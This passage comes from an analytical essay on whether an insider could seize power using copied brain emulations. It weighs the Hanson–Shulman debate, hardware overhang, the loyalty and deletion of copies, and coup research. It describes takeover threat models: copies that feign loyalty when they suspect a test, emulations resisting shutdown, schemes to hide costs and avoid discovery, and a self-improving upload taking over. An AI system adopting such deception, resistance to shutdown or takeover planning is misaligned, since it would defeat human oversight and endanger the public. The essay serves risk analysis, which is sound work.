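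If memory is the limit, the budget at the start of this section needs changing. A slow copy takes up as much memory as a fast one, so slowing the copies down doesn't make room for more of them. Speeding them up takes almost no extra hardware at first, but eventually becomes impossible. The assessment's model advances in steps of 100 microseconds (millionths of a second), and all the chips must finish one step before any can start the next. With 20,000 chips, the calculations for a step take about 11 microseconds, which allows a speed factor of about 5 but not 10. At a speed factor of 100, each step would have to finish in one microsecond, about the time a signal takes to cross the network and return.

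On these figures, the opening example of a hundred copies at speed 100 is not feasible. The nearest equivalent is 2,000 copies at speed 5, which would do the same 10,000 years of work in a year and occupy every AI chip in the world. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that an emulated person would be very powerful through "fast, self-modified cognition". Later emulations on other hardware could fit that description, but the first ones would probably be too slow. Shulman asked Hanson to imagine an emulation that studied for a century in eight hours and then split into a million copies, each a thousand times faster than a person. The studying alone would require a speed of about 110,000. The million copies would need at least a hundred thousand times as many chips as the assessment expects to exist at the end of 2026.

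A more realistic insider might have 20 copies running at five times human speed, equal to 100 researchers. Over a one-year lead they would add 100 researcher-years to the project's 10,000, or one per cent. With b at 1, knowledge in Shulman's model would take 69 years to double for the first time if the copies worked alone on hardware that never improved. Shulman's argument also starts from the point where running a copied engineer costs less than hiring one, but the assessment puts an hour of an emulation's work at $8,000 to $40,000, compared with about $200 for a senior professional.

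An insider might still think the money well spent, since a market wage doesn't measure the value of a colleague who knows and shares the insider's plans. Costs could also fall a lot. The assessment cites an estimate that 10¹⁵ FLOPS may be enough to match the brain's cognitive work, about a thousandth of what its own reduced model needs. If engineers could cut both computation and memory by that much, the hardware for 20 copies could run 20,000. They might do this by training a smaller neural network to imitate the emulation. The assessment suggests that such a network might reproduce the next few seconds of someone's behaviour with fairly little computation, but expresses much less confidence about how the person's memories and beliefs would develop over months, which is how long an insider's plans might well take.

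### Hardware overhang

These estimates describe today's chips, and emulation is probably decades away. By then, the computing an emulation needs may cost far less. Researchers call computing power that builds up before anyone has the software to make full use of it a "hardware overhang". When the software arrives, it can immediately run on a very large scale.

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) starts from a forecast by several AI researchers that cheap computing will overtake the human brain, suitable software will follow within two decades, and human-level AI will therefore arrive before 2060. If the software takes longer, hardware keeps getting cheaper in the meantime, and the eventual change is more sudden. Sandberg, commenting on a blog as Anders3 (2010), added that an emulation project could end up in the same position if it got stuck on the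 neuroscience.

In each row of the roadmap's table, a million dollars buys one emulation 11 to 19 years after a billion dollars first does. A project that spent a billion dollars and succeeded as soon as the hardware allowed would therefore start with a single copy. If the neuroscience took another 11 to 19 years, the same billion would buy a thousand copies on the first day. The delay would make the first person copied much more powerful, even if the emulation were no better.

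How much an insider gains therefore depends on which of the required technologies is ready last. If it is computing, several teams will already have scans and working models, and will all be waiting for the same chips. The first emulation will be slow and extremely expensive, like Miller's, and the other teams will follow as soon as they can afford the hardware, so an insider will gain very little.

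If scanning is the last technology to be ready, the models and chips will already be in place when the first usable scan arrives. The project could start thousands of copies of its first subject almost immediately, while its rivals would still have to build or buy scanning equipment and spend months or years imaging a brain. Being the first person scanned would be most valuable in this scenario.

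If the last obstacle to emulation is understanding how neurons change as they learn, the project may already have scans of several people in storage when that problem is solved, and could start any of them that day. Power would then lie with whoever controlled the model and chose which scan to load, and being scanned first would matter less. This lead might be short because, according to the LessWrong assessment, the rules of learning are probably largely the same across brains. A rival with its own scans and chips could therefore catch up quickly by stealing or rediscovering those rules.

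Current evidence suggests that neuroscience is the bottleneck. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the 2025 report, identifies a lack of good experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms, as the main barrier to better models. If that stays true, there will likely be a large overhang of spare hardware when emulation arrives. But *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg 2014) simulated many histories of the field under different assumptions, and the technology that caused the delay varied among them. Computing was more often the obstacle when emulation arrived late, probably because emulation tends to come late in histories where it needs a lot of biological detail, which takes more computing power to run. A late arrival therefore doesn't guarantee spare hardware.

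Overhang has mixed effects on an insider. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's notes on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, lists several consequences that Bostrom drew from cheap hardware: the transition happens faster, one group is more likely to end up dominant, others have less time to respond, and small projects have a better chance. An insider would need only a small part of the project's machines to run a great many copies, which would be easier to arrange and harder to notice. The insider could also get much more done during a six-month lead, but overhang wouldn't lengthen that lead, and a rival that succeeded at the end of it would get just as many copies for its money.

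Some of the hardware may not be spare. If human-level AI comes before emulation, as most of the evidence suggests, AI systems will already be using the chips. According to the LessWrong assessment, the 20,000 H100s needed to run one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 instances of a leading AI model. An insider would have to take that capacity from paying customers or from the project's own research, and the people who lost it would want to know why.

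## Whether the copies would stay loyal

An insider's copies would start out wanting exactly what the insider wanted, but that would not guarantee their loyalty. If the insider wants a particular cause to win, the same outcome would satisfy every copy, but if the insider wants to be in charge, each copy would want that position for itself and only one could have it. The copies would also begin to change as soon as their experiences differed.

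The most detailed proposal for keeping copies alike is in Shulman's 2010 paper on superorganisms, his word for groups of related emulations whose members will accept deletion for the group's shared aims. He called it a very brief sketch and was thinking about economic competition and world government, not plots inside a laboratory, but the procedure would also suit a plotter.

### Starting again from the file

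To check whether copies would stay loyal, a plotting insider could start test copies from a saved state of an emulation and watch what they do in staged situations. One test might be a forged message from the project's security office, offering a pardon to any copy that confesses. If the test copies refuse this and every other temptation, the insider starts working copies from the same file. The insider deletes these after a short time, before their values can drift, and replaces them with fresh copies that have the original motives.

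Insiders could vet copies more thoroughly than any human organisation can vet its people. A security service has to investigate each recruit separately, but all copies from one file start out identical, so testing some of them gives evidence about all of them. Each test copy starts with no memory of earlier tests, so it can't learn from them. If working copies will run for only a day, a one-day test can cover that whole period.

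Shulman also expected brief copies to work better. An operator could save the person's state at peak alertness and start every short task with a copy in that state. He guessed this might multiply productivity severalfold on tasks of under an hour. Frequent resets might also hide flaws in early emulations, because slight errors in simulating learning or mood might not have time to build up in a copy that lasted a day.

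However, a disloyal copy will behave well if it suspects a test, and copies remember everything the insider knew at the time of the scan, including any plan to test them. The insider could make the tests look exactly like ordinary work, but this would only show how copies behave when somebody might be watching. Shulman also suggested observing the emulation's software directly. That would solve the problem if anyone could infer loyalty from voltages and synapse strengths, but a project able to copy a brain might still not know how.

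Resets also erase whatever the copies have learned. Seizing power takes a long time, and copies that wake each morning with the insider's memories from the day of the scan need a briefing on everything since. Notes can pass on facts but are a poor way to pass on skills. For longer jobs, Shulman proposed saving a copy's state as a new file once it had learned what it needed. In Hanson and Yudkowsky's book, he added that previous versions of the copies could test how learning had affected the group's values.

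Each time the insider updates the file, drift has another chance to get past the tests. Suppose the insider updates it once a week, and each update has a one per cent chance of introducing an undetected change in motives. Over a year, the chance of at least one such change is 41 per cent, and it would affect every copy started from the altered file. The one per cent is invented, since nobody knows how quickly a person's motives would shift in such strange circumstances.

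Hanson raised a related difficulty in a later blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*. Copies that do different jobs adapt to them, and what they learn may be hard to merge into one mind. The single copy that does best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist, so a group that keeps returning to one central version will innovate less. The insider could keep a separate file for each speciality, but those lines of copies would then diverge. Resets are therefore less effective at keeping copies loyal when the copies need to learn more.

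### Who would agree to deletion

Shulman relies on copies that accept being deleted. Whoever runs the computers could delete copies without their consent, but the copies would be doing skilled work on the project's own machines, and one that dreaded deletion could spend its time looking for a way to escape it.

He thinks some people would partly because of a view associated with the philosopher Derek Parfit, that personal identity is not what matters in survival. On this view, what matters is that someone in the future is psychologically connected to you, either directly or through a chain of overlapping connections. Remembering your experiences is one such connection. The cause of the connection may not matter, so the future person could perhaps have a new body or run on a computer.

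As evidence that many people think this way, Shulman cited the 2009 survey of philosophers, which included a question on whether a person survives a teletransporter that destroys their body and rebuilds it elsewhere. The sample was 931 philosophers from 99 departments (Bourget and Chalmers, *Philosophers on Philosophy*, 2023). According to a reader's comment on Christ and Pop Culture, 36.2 per cent answered survival, 31.1 per cent death and 32.7 per cent something else. The 2020 survey included a question on whether a person survives or dies when a digital emulation replaces their brain (PhilPapers, *Survey questions*).

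Neither question quite describes the position of a copy at the end of its shift. Someone who steps out of the teletransporter remembers stepping in, but the fresh copy that starts work tomorrow will remember nothing of today because it comes from the old file, which makes it more like a twin than a later self. Shulman admitted that the survey covered only a person's "descendants" and not their "copy-siblings". He answered, following Hanson, that some people might regard deletion as no worse than forgetting a night of carousing. That is much easier to believe about a copy that has lived for a day than about one that has lived for a year. Even philosophers who chose "survival" in the survey might not act on that view if they were about to be deleted.

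His other reason is that people die for things they value more than themselves. He suggests that a soldier willing to die for her country might do so a hundred million times if other copies would take up her projects. This argument seems the stronger of the two, since it doesn't depend on an unusual theory of survival. If it is right, the insiders to worry about are probably those devoted to a cause. Copies of someone who wants power for its own sake and thinks of deletion as death would make a poor superorganism. An ambitious person who sincerely regarded every copy as themselves might be an exception.

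Even a selfish insider would have a reason to become less selfish before being scanned. Shulman imagines a person, A, who cares about both of A's future copies, B and C. A is most likely to get what A wants if B and C also care about each other. Shulman also thinks operators could strengthen such feelings by trying different kinds of training on many copies and keeping those that responded best. These copies might be more loyal than the insider was, but perhaps also less like the insider.

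An insider might be able to avoid deleting copies by saving each one's final state and promising to run it again after the plan had succeeded. In his book with Yudkowsky, Hanson proposed that owners of ordinary working emulations might similarly guarantee them a retirement, perhaps an endless one in a cheap, slow virtual world. The copies would be unusually good judges of whether the insider keeps promises. But replacing 20 copies a day for a year would leave 7,300 people in storage, each expecting a future and possibly a share of the winnings.

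### Twins and factions

Hanson noted that twins quarrel and ideologues splinter, and took this as a sign that early copies would not cooperate well enough to sustain a strong cartel. He added that people would need time to learn how to alter human nature substantially. Shulman replied, also in Hanson and Yudkowsky's book, that nobody would have to alter it, because there were other ways to prevent drift. He argued that the copies would also know that breaking up their cartel too soon would lead to ruinous competition among emulations. They could settle disagreements by something like a vote and force the losers to comply.

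The reply gives the copies a good reason to want a cartel, but a weaker reason for any one of them to accept being outvoted in it. Political parties split even when everyone in them can see that a split will lose the election. Forcing outvoted copies to comply would work only if most copies were still loyal and the loyal ones controlled the computers.

Identical twins are the closest thing to copies available to study. In *Cooperation and competition between twins* (Segal and Hershberger, 1999), 59 identical and 37 fraternal pairs, aged 10 to 82, played a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, two players each choose whether to cooperate. Both do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each can do better still by not cooperating when the other does. The identical twins cooperated more often and more continuously than the fraternal twins. *Social Development of Twins* cites the result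 as a sign that having a genetically identical twin may encourage cooperation.

*Prosocial and self-interested intra-twin pair behavior in monozygotic and dizygotic twins* (2018) reports a larger experiment with younger children. It included 883 twins aged six and a half, from 139 identical and 302 fraternal pairs. Each child did a task for their own benefit and for their twin's. Identical twins did not perform significantly better for each other than fraternal twins did. The researchers took their results as support for the role of reciprocity, in which people help those with whom they have past and future dealings. If reciprocity is why twins help each other, deleting copies every day would remove one of the copies' reasons to do the same, since they would have no future dealings.

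These experiments are weak evidence about copies. They compare identical twins with fraternal ones, and identical twins could cooperate more and still betray each other fairly often. The stakes were also tiny compared with prison or deletion. Unlike twins, copies would share a complete set of memories, including any decision to seize power, but twins have had years of practice at being two people. This limited evidence is mildly unfavourable to Hanson's use of twins as an example of disloyalty.

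The more copies there are, the more loyal each would have to be. Suppose each has a one in a thousand chance of turning against the plan at some point, regardless of what the others do. With 20 copies, the chance that at least one turns is 2 per cent. With 2,000 copies, it is 86 per cent. In reality, copies made from the same file and put in the same situation would tend to decide the same way, at least early on. Betrayal might therefore be rarer than these figures suggest, but a whole shift of copies might change sides together.

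Hanson argued more broadly against superorganisms in *Shulman On Superorgs*. He said that winning species and organisations often achieve strong loyalty in small groups but much less in large ones, and that people who want exactly the same thing can still coordinate badly. He added that human minds already seem well adapted to loyal teams, so pushing them further would probably weaken other traits, such as mental agility. He also argued that emulations could get most of the benefits of coordination from property rights, contracts and trade, without sharing values.

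Hanson was answering the suggestion that superorganisms might come to dominate a civilisation, and his case against that is quite strong. It is less reassuring about an insider, because twenty copies working together for a year are a small team, and Hanson expects loyalty to work best in small teams. Conspirators also cannot enforce contracts in court, so they would need shared values more than an honest business does.

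### The "Evicting" dilemma

The copies discussed so far follow willingly. Shulman also argued that people would develop, for ordinary commercial reasons, powerful ways of controlling emulations, and that somebody could then use these methods to seize power. He made this argument in his 2008 post "'Evicting' Brain Emulations", which is reprinted in Hanson and Yudkowsky's book.

Hanson expected human investors to stay rich in an economy where most emulations earned barely enough to pay for their hardware. Shulman asked what would happen when such workers became obsolete. He imagined a Google server farm running millions of copies of a programmer called Alice. A new programming language replaces the one she knows, copies of Bob offer to do the work more cheaply, and Google prepares to shut the Alices down. The Alices are numerous and skilled, and other emulations that expect the same fate might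 side with them if they resisted.

According to Shulman, human owners would keep their wealth only if whole families of copies reliably let them, because somebody could coerce the copies or control their motives. If nobody can control the emulations, the owners will probably lose everything to them. But control good enough to prevent that would also make it feasible for someone to take over the world using a controlled population of emulations.

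Hanson rejected the idea that only abnormally obedient people would submit. He pointed out that ordinary people in many poor societies have accepted slavery, starvation and the killing of the unproductive, and that the vast majority of those societies were not totalitarian. He also listed six ways to avoid revolts without slavery. Shulman agreed that such methods could work, but thought this confirmed that Hanson's own scenario depended on powerful methods of control. Hanson answered that being able to repossess a worker's hardware and check their work history was far from enough to produce a world dictatorship.

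The argument depends on whether methods that prevent a revolt would also help someone take over. Hanson's six methods differ a good deal in how much they would help.

| Hanson's method of avoiding revolts | Likely value to someone planning a takeover |
|---|---|
| Hardware that can track and disable a copy | Some: it can punish refusal, but can't make anyone work with initiative |
| Introducing better versions slowly | Little: it works by making joint action harder |
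| Spreading out copies that will become obsolete together | Little, for the same reason |
| Training a copy group in several skills | Little: it gives the group a future, but no reason to obey |
| Choosing copies with no history of revolt, even in simulations | High: the same simulations could select copies that would join a coup |
| Having copies of the same mind own the hardware and switch it off | High, if those owners are part of the plot |

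Shulman's dilemma therefore fails as stated. Owners can prevent a revolt just by stopping emulations from acting together, but seizing power requires the emulations to act together, skilfully and probably in secret. A person could have enough control over emulations to prevent a revolt but not enough to seize power with them. Owners would also have the support of courts and police, which a plotter would lack.

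A narrower version of the argument still holds. Once people can test a mind in simulations before putting it to work, whoever controls the files can decide what to test for. An insider could select for willingness to join a coup using the same equipment an employer would use to select for peacefulness. The dilemma also applies only to controlling people who would rather not obey. If the insider's own copies already want the takeover, the insider would have a following even if Hanson is right about the limits of control.

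### The original and the copies

In Extropy, Hanson assumed "for simplicity" that the original would keep all unique possessions and relationships, such as a painting, a spouse or a job, and that the copy would start from scratch. That may be fair for a lawyer who agrees to the terms in advance. But the copy remembers buying the painting and marrying the spouse, and no law yet settles what the original owns and what the copy owns.

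Even very close twins have needed firm rules. *Twin Mythconceptions* (Segal, 2017) describes Chang and Eng, conjoined identical twins who married two sisters in 1843. The families kept separate households, and the brothers divided their time fairly by spending three days at a time in each. An original and a copy might find sharing harder, because they would both remember the same wedding, while Chang and Eng each had his own wife and home.

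A living original would hold most of the advantages at first, because the copies would need someone whose face the project's guards recognise, whose signature the bank accepts and whose messages colleagues answer. But copies running at five times human speed would live through 40 hours while the original slept for eight, and at 100 times they would live through about a month, so they would have to make many decisions alone. Once they had money and machines of their own, they would no longer need the original, who would be slow to work with and whose secrets they would know. The original could guess what the copies might do by imagining being in their place. A careful original would keep control of the power switch, which would be difficult if the copies administered the servers.

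Resetting the copies to the saved scan each day would help the original stay in command, because the copies would have little time to develop ambitions of their own and would start each morning having only just agreed to the plan. But the original would keep changing. After two years, the original may have lost their nerve or become interested mainly in getting rich, and the copies would still be loyal to the plan as it stood on the day of the scan.

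Putting one long-running copy in charge would not prevent drift. The leader would have to remember what the group has done and what it plans to do next, so it couldn't be reset to the saved file each night. At a speed factor of 5, it would age ten years in two calendar years, making it the member most likely to drift.

If the scan kills the original, as present methods would, the copies have equal claims to the original's property and position. The insider could decide beforehand that the first copy to run will lead and the others will obey. Every copy would remember accepting this rule before knowing which copy they would be. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson likewise supposes that emulations will agree to the terms of their lives before they exist, but he expects a legal system to uphold property rights. Conspirators would have to rely on their own resolve and on whoever controlled the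 machines to enforce their agreement. An insider who wanted personal power and made 20 copies would also be accepting a 95 per cent chance of waking up as a subordinate.

A copy might expose the plot. It could have motives the insider never had, such as fear of deletion or anger at its treatment, and the project could offer it legal protection and a safe place to run. If it remembered the planning, it could describe it. The risk would be greater if the insider formed the plan only after the scan, since copies made from that scan would never have agreed to it. They might be easy to persuade, because they think so much like the insider, but they would lack whatever experiences had changed the insider's mind.

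The law would also affect whether the copies stayed loyal. Hanson asked in Extropy which copies should be punished for the crimes of any one of them. If the authorities would delete the entire copy group, a copy that confessed would be deleted too, and fear would help keep the copies loyal. If the authorities would spare an informer, each copy would have a reason to confess before the others did, and would know from its own thoughts how tempted the others were.

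## From a lead inside the project to control outside it

Even if twenty copies cooperated fully and kept the plan secret, they would still be programs running on other people's machines, without bodies or bank accounts. To gain control outside the project, an insider would also need hardware, money, physical force, legal authority and enough time before anyone found out, and the plan could fail for lack of any one of these.

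### What loyal copies would lack

At first, hardware and money are one problem. By the earlier estimates, 20 copies would occupy about 400,000 H100s, which would cost roughly $800,000 an hour to rent, or $7 billion a year. No engineer could hide that bill, and few executives could. The project might pay it because it wants the copies' work, but then the copies would run only as long as managers thought the work was worth the money. A manager could end the plot without knowing about it by moving the machines to another job.

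In Hanson and Yudkowsky's book, Shulman suggested ways for a project to earn money without attracting attention. Fast emulations could write music, books and computer games, and sell them through an existing company that the project's backers had bought, without saying who made them. They could also staff phone sex lines over the internet while their software stayed on the project's own machines. At the running costs estimated earlier, the phone lines would lose a lot of money.

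Force would be harder for the copies to obtain. Shulman imagined them directing people who wore cameras, microphones and remote-controlled bombs, and in another version controlling military robots. But people threatened this way would have strong reason to look for an escape, and the robots would belong to an army, which would first have to give the copies access.

Legal authority is limited too, because a living insider can sign contracts and give orders only as far as the job allows. The head of a laboratory can't command a battalion, and a court could freeze the project's accounts however loyal the copies were. Every purchase, contract and recruit would also reveal part of the plan to another outsider, so gaining money or force would make discovery more likely.

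If, for illustration, each of the five conditions had an independent 80 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all five hold would be 33 per cent. At 50 per cent each, it would be 3 per cent. In practice the conditions would tend to hold or fail together, since money buys hardware and legal authority brings police and soldiers. A government already has all four, so copies that might be almost powerless in a start-up could be formidable in a ministry.

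### How long a lead would last

Hanson opened the 2008 exchange by describing a crowded race. Once a billion dollars could buy a one per cent chance of success, he wrote in his book with Yudkowsky, dozens of groups would try. Most would fail within a decade, and their failures would show the others what to avoid. When one succeeded, even at enormous expense, the news would attract so much investment that the leader could hardly stay more than about a year ahead. The first team to emulate someone might not be the first to sell emulations, and the first to sell might not be the first to make them really cheap. Much would depend on thousands of small improvements and on relations with suppliers and regulators. Hanson couldn't see how any leader could take over the world unless there was a strong world government or a powerful cartel, though its owners might earn trillions and its country might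 dominate as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution.

Shulman answered that copying would create the cartel. The leading project would copy a few clever people with the right skills and a common ideology. It would then have millions of workers who all started with the same aims, instead of thousands of experts it might hire. They would buy up much of the world's computing hardware, in several countries, make emulations about ten times more efficient, and bargain with governments as a single body. He called this an "utterly unprecedented combination of cohesion and scale". Hanson did not accept this argument, and doubted that even twins would cooperate so well.

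They also disagreed about leaks. Hanson thought humans got so far ahead of chimpanzees because chimpanzees couldn't pick up human innovations. Farmers and industrialists had far smaller leads because other people could imitate them, and he expected emulation projects to leak in the same way. Shulman replied that organisations quite commonly keep technical secrets for a few months, and armies for much longer, when their people support the aim. He wrote that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had trouble keeping secrets from the Soviet Union because many of its scientists supported communism, but was better at keeping them from the Nazis.

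If Shulman is right about who leaks, copying would help with secrecy, because twenty copies could do the work of a hundred people without adding any humans who might talk. But the project would still employ the people who built the first emulation, and they could do a lot of damage without revealing the method. News that emulation works would be enough to attract rival funding and governments. Stealing the emulation's file would help a rival even more, since it would contain both the program and, if the person emulated was an engineer, someone who understood it.

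The third disagreement was over research. Shulman argued that a project that alone knew how to make cheap emulations would get vastly more from each dollar of research than anyone else. Hanson replied that profits are only wealth, which doesn't make a firm better at finding new ideas, and that anyone else with wealth can also invest in research. Miller added that a rival with good prospects could borrow all the money it wanted. Shulman accepted this only if lenders still expected repayment and no government seized the firm.

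Miller's point addresses money but not time, because a rival with unlimited credit would still have to scan a brain and get a model working. But the advantage Shulman describes begins only once copies become cheaper than the people they replace, and on the estimates given earlier, the first copies would cost far more. The advantage would therefore begin some time after the first emulation, perhaps years after. A different project might be the first to make emulations cheap, in which case the advantage would go to its insiders rather than to the first person copied.

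Hanson cited Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, as a precedent for a team that failed to turn early insight into dominance. In 1962 Engelbart set out to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 he showed an audience of a thousand the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team broke up. Hanson argued that the team fell short because most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of users and builders. Yudkowsky objected that a mouse doesn't design better mice. Copied engineers would design better tools, so Engelbart is a weak precedent for a project that can afford many copies. His case is more relevant to a project that has only 20 copies and is worried about money.

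Copies that ran faster than humans could do more with whatever lead remained. Yudkowsky calculated that at ten thousand times human speed, a group 50 minutes ahead of its rivals would be about a year ahead in its own time. At five times human speed, copies would need ten weeks to live through a year, which is long enough for a resignation, an audit or a newspaper story.

### Whether the leader would still want to trade

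In his book with Yudkowsky, Hanson argued that even a leader well ahead of everyone else would have little reason to attack them, because self-interest would keep discouraging rich and powerful people from wrecking things, as it does now. He saw emulation as one more technology that beats competitors by lowering costs. Firms and countries would adopt it because they profited from it, unlike nuclear weapons, which are good only for war.

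Shulman replied that self-interest protects weaker people only while the strong can trade with them or tax them. If emulations drove the value of human labour below the cost of keeping a person alive, only altruism would protect them. The leader might not be tempted by profit either, because a chief executive who expected sales of emulations to wreck the economy would wonder where to spend the money. Shulman expected most leading groups to begin by disarming everyone else, and to kill only as needed to stop others developing the same technology. But he would not be surprised if a secure elite, such as the top ten thousand party members in North Korea, chose to keep the future's resources for themselves. Even a group that began with noble intentions might gradually come to do the same.

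Hanson's best answer is in an older essay, "Dreams of Autarky", which he excerpted during the debate. He thought futurists habitually expect too much autarky, or self-sufficiency. They imagine a small group outgrowing the world through its own discoveries, although progress in every field now depends on progress elsewhere. Small isolated groups do become more capable over time, but groups that trade also improve and stay far ahead.

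Both arguments seem right, but for different periods. In the first year or two after a breakthrough, the copies would depend on people to make chips, run power stations and replace broken parts. Trade would benefit them then, and attacking the wider economy would disrupt their own supplies. Shulman's argument applies once emulations and machines can do all of that work. By then, if Hanson is right about leaks, others would have emulations too. So the leader would have to use the early period to gain a lasting political position, by stopping rivals without wrecking the economy that supplied the chips.

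### Expecting a war

A week after the exchange began, Hanson complained in a post called "Total Tech Wars" that such talk was itself dangerous. A total war exists, he wrote, as soon as any substantial group believes it does. The group decides that its opponents want complete victory, so it refuses to share technology, cuts out luxuries and tolerates little dissent. Its opponents see this and do the same. Years may pass before anyone attacks, because the best strategy may be to grow first and strike at the end. He argued that people frame almost any big new technology this way, and that governments have wasted a great deal of money on races because they overestimated the value of winning. He thought it would be much better for emulation firms to seek profits and become dependent on each other.

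Shulman had already said he did not think peace was impossible. He wanted treaties backed by inspections, because the only alternative he could see was to trust the motives of whoever was ahead. Yudkowsky replied to Hanson by distinguishing three kinds of technology. With the first, nobody can pull far ahead, even by keeping secrets. With the second, a leader can pull ahead only if groups keep their discoveries secret. With the third, one group will at some point be able to take over no matter what the others do. He argued that expecting a war can help cause one only with the second kind, because that is the only kind where sharing makes a difference.

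Hanson makes a concession in his post that narrows the disagreement. If scanning and modelling were ready long before computers became cheap, he expected a fairly smooth transition. But if one group made the last breakthrough in modelling when running an emulation already cost far less than human wages, it could gain enormous wealth very suddenly. If that group believed it was in a total war, it might use the breakthrough to gain an overwhelming military advantage. This is the hardware overhang described earlier, and both men treat it as dangerous. Much of their dispute is therefore about which technology arrives last.

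War talk would also help an insider, though neither of them makes this point. People who think their project is in a race for survival have reasons to keep its work secret, choose its subjects for loyalty and silence staff who object. An insider who wanted those measures for private reasons could argue for them by citing the enemy everyone else already fears.

### When the government steps in

In Hanson and Yudkowsky's book, Shulman describes how the loyal state programme discussed earlier could lead to world domination. Some copies take control of military robots and vehicles, and others watch the population. The government is then safe from its own citizens, and a foreign attack would mean nuclear war. Meanwhile other copies, working thousands or millions of times faster than people, improve themselves, build up infrastructure within days and extend their control to the rest of the planet.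 By the estimates given earlier, early emulations would be far slower than this, so the last stage would take much longer, if it happened at all.

Hanson replied in "When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap" that strange new ways of life usually spread despite attempts to stop them. Hunters found farming repugnant and farmers found industry repugnant, but the few groups that adopted the new way gained so much that the rest converted or were displaced. Shulman thought this had happened because many tribes and states were competing and no one could impose a policy on all of them. He wrote that the number of independent governments was falling and that the leading power would be tempted to use its early advantage to prevent competition altogether.

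Shulman then asked Hanson how likely it was that a secret government project with a six-month lead could use methods of controlling emulations to establish a single world authority, and why the probability should be below one per cent. Hanson didn't give a number. He said that Shulman seemed to have a detailed model of how a world dictatorship arises and needed to convince people of it. Shulman said he did have such a model, but that explaining it properly would take several posts. The exchange ended without an account of how a six-month lead would become lasting control, which is the step that matters most.

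Shulman expected governments to seize the technology under national security law, so a private project might not stay private. Miller expected the American and Chinese armed forces to face a prisoner's dilemma. Each would prefer that both slow down and take care, but each would do better by rushing, whatever the other did.

This is plausible if the government understands the emulation's importance. But the first emulation may be slow, extremely expensive and less impressive than the AI systems already on sale, so officials could easily treat it as a scientific curiosity. Hanson expected emulations to need months or years of regulatory approval, which is milder than seizure and probably more familiar. The threat of seizure could also make matters worse, because a company that fears losing everything has a reason to hide its progress, and that secrecy would help an insider.

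Nationalisation would end some plots. Once auditors, soldiers and security officers arrived, an executive running unapproved copies might lose access overnight. But the state would need people who understood the system, and the copied engineers might understand it best, so it would probably keep them. The owners would lose power to ministers, generals and intelligence chiefs, who would now decide which files to run. They would also decide whether loyalty meant loyalty to a constitution, an agency or a president, each of which would require a different test.

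Unlike the old insiders, the new ones could also pay for the machines with public money, classify the work and call on armed force, and they could do much of this openly. In episode 46 of the podcast *AXRP*, on how AI might help people stage coups, the researcher Tom Davidson points out that a head of state can claim a legitimate reason for each step. Courts, legislatures and rival agencies might still object, and a state has many more people with the standing to refuse an order than a company does. Government ownership is therefore safer than private ownership only if those people can see what the project is doing and stop it.

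### Why a coup depends on other people

An insider who wanted to rule a country would still have to persuade its armed forces to obey or stand aside. Naunihal Singh's *Seizing power* draws on 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. According to Singh, about half of coups fail, and the stronger side doesn't always win. He describes a coup as a coordination game, a situation where everyone "has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *anyone planning a coup should read this first*).

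The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains that officers in a coup can rarely tell who is winning, and that picking the losing side is extremely dangerous. So each tries to guess what the others will do. Davidson describes how this can let a minority win. Even if two thirds of an army would rather keep the old government, each soldier may obey the new one if the others seem to be obeying it, because none of them can safely ask around. The same guessing can also make a coup fail. Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, recounts Singh's example of the Soviet Union in 1991, where the plotters had far more power than Boris Yeltsin's supporters. Yeltsin's side convinced the country that the plotters were old, isolated and losing their troops. The plotters were almost certain that their soldiers would disobey, so they called off their attack on parliament,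 and the coup collapsed.

Insiders who copied themselves would not need to recruit an inner circle, at least for work that doesn't require a body. Ordinary conspirators have to approach people one at a time, and anyone they approach might report the plot. Copies that shared the plan from the start would know roughly what the others expected, and could do the planning, programming and writing that a plotter would otherwise have to entrust to other people.

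Copies would help much less with people outside the plot. An officer deciding whether to obey wants to know what other officers will do, and knowing that 20 copies of an engineer support the original wouldn't help. Singh finds that coups led by senior generals succeed more often, partly because generals have the connections to make success look certain. Most emulation staff have no such connections, and copying someone doesn't raise their rank. Copies could argue with many people at once and perhaps change their expectations, but the government could broadcast too. Orbach notes that the Turkish plotters of 2016 seized a major television station, but the president still reached the nation through an aide's phone.

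Orbach also thinks Singh gives too little weight to what people regard as legitimate, and complains that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana. In Germany in July 1944, both the plotters and their opponents assumed that soldiers would not follow a coup while Hitler lived, and the plotters lost support when the radio announced that he had survived. In Japan in 1936, junior officers with more than a thousand soldiers held much of central Tokyo until the emperor ordered the army to put them down, after which nobody important could support them. These cases suggest that copies would also struggle to be accepted as legitimate. Many people might refuse to take orders from software, even software that remembered being a respected colleague, and an insider whose body had died in the scanner could not appear in public to reassure them.

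A plotter also needs society to keep working afterwards. In the AXRP interview, Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed back power because discontent was so widespread. He thinks very capable AI could change this by replacing people who refuse to cooperate. A few dozen copies could not replace a country's civil servants, engineers and police, but millions of cheap copies with machines to operate might. If the copies already controlled the software that ran the army's weapons, the officers' opinions would matter much less.

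### Bostrom's lone upload

Bostrom's scenario, in which a single self-improving emulation takes over, avoids several of these difficulties. The emulation has no accomplices who could betray it. If it becomes superhuman in days, it doesn't have to keep a secret for months. If it also designs advanced nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom, it might make its own hardware and weapons and need no money or soldiers.

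The outcome depends almost entirely on how fast that change happens. Bostrom says that the emulation's intellectual superiority "may well give it correspondingly great power", but he doesn't explain how. Until the runaway began, the emulation would be running on hardware that its colleagues could switch off, and it would need more of that hardware to improve. If the improvement took months, its colleagues would see the computing bill rise and have time to investigate.

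The step from designs to physical power is harder still. Hanson argued in his autarky essay that a small factory able to make almost anything would need complete automation, including quality control, waste handling and recovery from errors. Yudkowsky, who was much more worried than Hanson, imagined the world ending within about five minutes if a single emulation appeared today inside a working nanofactory. But his example starts with the factory already built. Without one, the emulation would have to send its designs to people in laboratories and workshops and wait for them to build and test each part, and it would be relying on none of them asking what the parts were for.

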